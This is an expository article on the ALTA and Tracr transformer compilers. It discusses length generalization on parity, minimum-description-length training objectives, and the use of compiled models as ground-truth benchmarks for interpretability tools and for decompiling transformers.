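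The idea behind the theorem still holds if two weights can change together. If the weight for b = 1 decreases and the bias increases by the same amount, the hidden unit gives the same results on both inputs, but the penalty falls. When both weights reach 0, the unit is the same one the compiler would produce for the shorter rule "if a = 0, set a to 1".

The gap does not affect the experiments, because Shaw and colleagues removed only unused rules and assumed that the remaining conditions were all necessary.

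### Do transformers prefer shallow algorithms?

Researchers often suggest that neural networks favour simple solutions, but whether they do depends on how simplicity is measured. If it were measured by the number of ALTA rules, training should favour Sequential (Relative), which has seven, over the minimal Sum + Modulo program, which has 31. The models trained end to end behaved more like Sum + Modulo. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training may instead favour algorithms that need few layers. Sum + Modulo needs only one, and on SCAN two layers in each half of the model were enough to fit the training data.

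Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, found similar evidence in graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph. They trained the networks on two ways of exploring a graph. Breadth-first search explores all neighbours at the same distance together, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. On larger graphs than those in training, average accuracy was about 95% for breadth-first search and 12% for depth-first search.

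Breadth-first search also has shorter traces, which might have made it easier to learn. When Saldyt and Kambhampati made its traces sequential, accuracy was still 93%. Accuracy for depth-first search was only 12%, even with simplified traces. Removing the traces raised accuracy slightly, to 99% for breadth-first search and 16% for depth-first search. Traces may have helped more in ALTA's parity experiment because the compiler had already fixed the encoding and attention, although the architectures and tasks also differ.

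The parity results are weaker evidence that training favors algorithms with few layers than they first appear. The models with absolute encoding did no better than chance on longer strings, which is closer to the trace-supervised results for Sequential (Absolute) than to those for Sum + Modulo. Even the models with relative encoding only loosely resembled Sum + Modulo. The model trained on Sum + Modulo traces scored 78% on longer strings and 50% on those with more than 20 ones. If all its errors were on strings with more than 20 ones, those strings made up about 44% of the longer test strings. On the other 56%, the best end-to-end model would then have been right only about 75% of the time, and the 40-layer model with shared weights and relative encoding about 59%.

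Two models with similar scores may use different algorithms. Checking this would require examining the trained weights or extracting a program from them. Training may also miss a deep solution because it is harder to reach, even if the optimizer has no bias toward shallow solutions among those it can reach.

Whether training finds an algorithm also depends on how the model uses its layers during training. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained models that repeat the same block of layers, with the number of repetitions depending on the input. For an n-bit parity string, the model ran the block n times, and training then compared its answer with the correct one. Training used the number of steps but no intermediate values.

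Strings of different lengths therefore trained the same block at different depths. The block might have to produce the answer after ten steps for one string and after nine for a shorter one, which encouraged it to learn a step that worked repeatedly. Fan and colleagues found that this greatly improved length generalization on several algorithmic tasks. ALTA's end-to-end models used the same number of layers for every string, so despite their failure, training on final answers may still produce a sequential algorithm if the number of steps is also provided.

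### Rewarding short descriptions

Training could also use an objective that favours the general algorithm. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) studied objectives based on minimum description length. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model itself and the data with the model's help. A model that captures a real regularity should need fewer bits than one that stores many special cases.

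The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. To connect it to transformers, the researchers used ALTA to build a transformer encoder that emulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Extra tokens before the input hold the machine's program, and the other weights act as an interpreter. The encoder needs more layers for longer computations and more tokens for more memory. Using this construction, the researchers proved that some description-length objectives for transformers have a minimum within a constant of optimal compression as the numbers of layers and tokens grow.

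They also built a version that ordinary optimizers can work with. It gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value and minimizes

model cost + data cost = KL(q ‖ p) − log₂ P(answers | inputs).

Here q is the distribution over the weights after training, and p is a prior distribution shared by groups of weights, which training also adjusts. The KL divergence measures how many bits it takes to specify q given p. Weights take few bits to specify if they cluster around a few values. For example, if half the weights in a group are −1 and half are 1, each weight takes one bit under a prior with a narrow peak at each value.

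Shaw and colleagues tested this objective on parity with 42-layer transformers, again training on inputs of up to 20 bits and testing on 21 to 40. Two models started from random weights, and a third started from the weights of ALTA's sequential program. They adapted those weights to a model with normalization because they could not train such a deep model without it.

| Starting weights | Objective | Model cost (bits) | Data cost (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
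|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | standard | not applicable | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| ALTA | description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three models were fully accurate on the training data. Standard training creates little pressure toward the ALTA weights, since the randomly initialized model already fits 100,000 examples with a data cost of only 25 bits. Under the new objective, the ALTA weights have a total cost lower by a factor of about 3,000. But the optimizer never came close to that solution from random weights, so the immediate obstacle for this objective was finding good weights. Without the ALTA weights, the researchers could not have known that a solution with such a low total cost existed, and might have blamed the objective for the 60.4% result.

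Switching from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent did not help. The number of bits needed to encode the model fell from 2.8 to 2.4 million, but the number needed to encode the data rose from about 240 to 158,000, and accuracy on longer strings fell to 49.6%. The same problem appeared in a tiny MLP that only had to copy four bits. Training it from random weights gave a total of 337 bits at best, compared with 99 for weights chosen by hand. The learned prior had collapsed into a single broad peak instead of several narrow ones, so precise weights took many bits to encode. The researchers suggest looking for training methods that prevent this collapse, or other objectives with similar guarantees.

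The experiment gives less evidence that the objective would always select an algorithm that generalizes, because it compares one compact, correct program with two trained models that are not compact. A harder test would include compiled weights for a program such as Sum + Modulo, which is also compact and fits the training data but fails on strings with more ones. If those weights needed fewer bits than the sequential program's, even perfect optimization would lead to the wrong algorithm.

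## How does ALTA compare with Tracr for testing interpretability tools?

Researchers use interpretability tools to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. These explanations are hard to grade because nobody knows the trained model's true mechanism. A compiled model's mechanism is the program it was compiled from, so researchers can check an explanation against that program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists compiled models among the ways to build benchmarks with this kind of ground truth.

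Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools, and several benchmarks now use it. Shaw and colleagues mention such testing only as a possible future use of ALTA.

### How Tracr compiles a program

One of Tracr's standard examples, `frac_prevs`, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The RASP program has three lines:

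- `is_x` marks the positions whose token is "x".
- `prevs` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs` averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

Tracr turns a program into weights in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each node can produce. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
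3. It translates each node separately. Operations on single entries, such as `is_x`, become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, a set of dimensions that no other variable uses in any layer.
6. It assembles the weight matrices.

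The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. One MLP and one attention head perform all the computation. The model still needs two layers because attention comes before the MLP in each layer, and this program needs the MLP to run first.

### Forcing variables to share dimensions

Trained networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Tracr models have no superposition because each variable has its own subspace, but Lindner and colleagues used them to study it. They added a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, made every layer read and write through it, and trained only that matrix. The loss penalized wrong outputs and any difference between the layer outputs of the compressed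 and original models.

The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the task mostly kept separate dimensions, the position variables overlapped, and the tokens other than "x" were no longer represented.

For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's was only about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original stores each token's target position in one-hot form, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. Compression made the model more realistic, but the program no longer described exactly how the model worked.

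### Benchmarks built on Tracr

Writing RASP programs by hand is slow. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) used language models to help produce 121 programs and released them with their compiled models. GPT-4-turbo, one of the best models tested, wrote correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 test tasks, compared with 96% of the same tasks in Python.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to copy the mechanisms of Tracr models. The training uses interchange interventions, which run a model on two inputs and copy one component's activations from the second run into the first. For example, `frac_prevs` gives 1, 1/2 on the input `x, a`. If `is_x` takes its values from the input `a, x` instead, the output should become 0, 1/2. Training pushes the new model to respond to such swaps as the program would. It also swaps the activations of components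 that have no role in the program and penalizes any effect on the output.

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these to evaluate five methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that produce a behaviour. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, beat a method that learns which components to mask (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC did not differ significantly from a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. The simpler version of edge attribution patching did poorly.

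Later benchmarks reuse this approach. *MIB* (2025) includes a six-layer model trained in the same way, because known connections let researchers measure precision and recall. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to add 30 TracrBench programs to InterpBench, but only 8 of the retrained models passed their checks. They then trained a graph neural network on some models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. AUROC is roughly the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

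That result overstates the network's accuracy. The median true circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's connections, so a method can rank most false connections low and still put many of them near the top. When Tan and colleagues allowed each predicted circuit no more connections than the true one, the network's median precision was 0.534 and its median recall was 0.462. Comparing predictions with known circuits exposed this weakness but did not settle which method is best, since ACDC moved to first place under a different way of computing AUROC.

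Finding a circuit is only the first part of explaining it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models 84 InterpBench circuits and asked the models to assign each of the 163 components one of five roles, describe in words what it does, and infer the overall task. The models could run experiments on the circuits.

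| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

Of the 163 components, 72 have the same role, so the role scores should be compared with the 44% that a model would get by always giving that answer. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models did only moderately well on them. Tracr-based circuits also have an advantage over famous circuits in real language models, because a language model may have memorized the published explanations of the famous ones.

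### The two compilers side by side

| | Tracr | ALTA |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | decoder-only code, with an optional mask for later positions; separate weights in each layer | encoder; the same weights in every layer |
| Loops | none; the program fixes the number of layers | yes; the number of layers can depend on the input |
| Attention conditions | any test that compares two categorical variables | equality or set membership, or a relative position |
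| If a head selects nothing | it attends to the start token | the output is undefined |
| MLP encoding of categorical variables | lookup tables | one hidden unit per transition rule |
| Numbers in the MLP | rounded to values that the compiler works out | rounded to values that the programmer lists |
| Layer normalization | none | none |
| Training with compiled weights | a compression matrix, with the other weights frozen | the MLP alone, from traces; in 2025, a whole model after the addition of normalization |
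| Main uses so far | benchmarks for interpretability tools; superposition | what transformers can represent and learn |

Tracr is the practical choice for testing interpretability tools today. Its models have separate weights for each layer, as most transformers do, and TracrBench and InterpBench provide many of them ready-made. TracrBench also supplies its models in the format used by TransformerLens, a common interpretability library.

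### What ALTA models could add

Shaw and colleagues did not test any interpretability tools, so the possible benefits and problems of using ALTA have to be inferred from how it works.

One benefit of ALTA would be that we know when each hidden unit should be on. In the parity program, the unit for rule R2 is on only when four conditions hold, one of which is `parity` = 1. Suppose a tool describes this unit as a detector for `parity` = 1. On the input [1, 0, 1], the model has two layers and three positions, so the unit could be on in six places. If the tool's description were right, it would be on in five of them, but it is on only at the last position in layer 2. Hidden units in a Tracr lookup table also have known meanings, but ALTA's sparser rules give more general conditions to compare with the tool's description.

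ALTA variables can also change from layer to layer, whereas a Tracr variable keeps the first value it receives. For example, `parity` at the last position of [1, 0, 1] stays 1 in the first layer and becomes 0 in the second. ALTA's interpreter records every change, which would help researchers test probes, the simple classifiers they train to read a variable from the residual stream. If a probe predicted the final parity before the model had computed it, the probe would have to be relying on something else.

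The third benefit is size. The circuits that Khan and colleagues used have about two components on average and ten at most. ALTA's SCAN program is much larger, with 13 attention heads, and a tool that works on two components might fail on it.

### What shared layers would complicate

Most circuit-finding tools treat each layer's attention heads and MLP as separate components. On a string of 20 bits, the Sequential (Relative) parity program runs for 20 layers, each with two heads and one MLP. Such a tool would count 60 components and 1,750 pairs in which one component could feed another, even though the model contains only three distinct components, repeated 20 times.

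The tool might therefore report the same head in many layers, and the benchmark would need a rule for scoring this. If the tool found a head in 15 of the 20 layers, that could count as one success or as 15 successes and five failures. The right answer may also depend on the input, because the useful computation for each position happens in a different layer.

Interventions would need similar care, because editing a head's weights changes it in every layer, while replacing its output in one layer leaves the head unchanged in the other 19. Existing tools might also need new code to handle shared weights and ALTA's clipped ReLU. The extra work would be most worthwhile for people who study looped transformers, because a good explanation of these models should recognize that the layers repeat the same step.

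### Are compiled models too artificial?

The main objection to both compilers is that their models look very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that no features are in superposition. A tool tuned on such models might work only on them. ALTA has the same problem. Each variable has its own dimensions, most weights are zero, and in the parity program every hidden unit is either fully on or fully off.

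Thurnherr and Scheurer accept the objection when Tracr models are used to develop interpretability tools, but not when they are used to test them. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr models, which are simpler. On this view, a method's failure on Tracr models is evidence against it, although success proves little.

Lindner and colleagues likewise describe such tests as a "minimum bar", but add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have. This may have affected InterpBench, whose models had very small gradients. Gupta and colleagues suggest this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. A low score may therefore reflect how researchers made the test model, so failure is weaker evidence against a method than Thurnherr and Scheurer's argument implies.

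Lindner and colleagues suggest making the models less artificial by rotating the residual stream, so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions. The surrounding weights can be adjusted for the rotation so that the model still computes the same function. In an ALTA model, this would hide the variables and preserve the condition for every hidden unit, but the units would still be unnaturally clean.

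Retraining an ALTA model by the InterpBench method would change it more thoroughly, but the model would probably lose the detailed ground truth that makes ALTA attractive, because the method matches attention heads and whole MLPs to the program but not single hidden units.

### Compiling only part of a model

Another approach is to compile one part of a network and train the rest. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cajal, a small programming language for this purpose. Its compiler represents "true" as (1, 0), "false" as (0, 1) and a function as a matrix. With some exceptions, a program must use each variable exactly once, which ensures that it compiles to a linear map.

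In one example, a network receives an image of a handwritten digit. If the digit is a 1, the network should return the image; otherwise, it should turn the digit into a 1. The programmer writes the "if" in Cajal, and the network learns to recognize and draw a 1. Gradients can pass through the compiled part, so the learned parts can be trained while connected to it. In the experiments, networks with compiled parts learned faster and from less data.

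*Compiling to transformers*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies Cajal to transformers. In the experiments, a program that reverses a sequence under some condition was put into an attention head, and the model then learned to use it through gradient descent. Researchers could check whether an interpretability tool finds that program among learned weights, which is a more realistic test than a fully compiled model. They would still have no ground truth for the parts that the model learned.

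Researchers have also compiled programs into pretrained language models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes a project that compiled a processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B. Chawla and Dhiman themselves compiled a small story generator into a related model.

### Do trained transformers contain short programs?

The realism objection would be weaker if trained transformers implemented programs like the ones researchers compile. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* tests whether they do by converting transformers into programs, the reverse of what Tracr does. Its method first rewrites a small trained transformer as an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP. This program is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. With four attention heads per layer, the two starting variables become 11 after one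 layer, 56 after two and 281 after three.

The second step removes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces learned matrices with simple operations where possible. A program counts as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the model's at every position that matters for training.

The method often recovered short programs from models that worked on inputs longer than those in training. Some of these programs found the most common token by counting, some copied text by looking up what had followed a token earlier, and others kept track of open brackets. The method did not recover such programs from models that failed on longer inputs.

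Compiled programs may therefore be reasonable stand-ins for small models only if those models generalize. The parity models that Shaw and colleagues trained end to end did not. However, the decompiler cannot be used on them, because they were encoders and it handles only decoders similar to GPT-2.

Failed decompilations are harder to interpret than successful ones, because the model may have no short program or may have one that the method cannot extract. The first step of decompilation assumes that layer normalization can be replaced by a linear operation, which tends to be true for the models that generalize.
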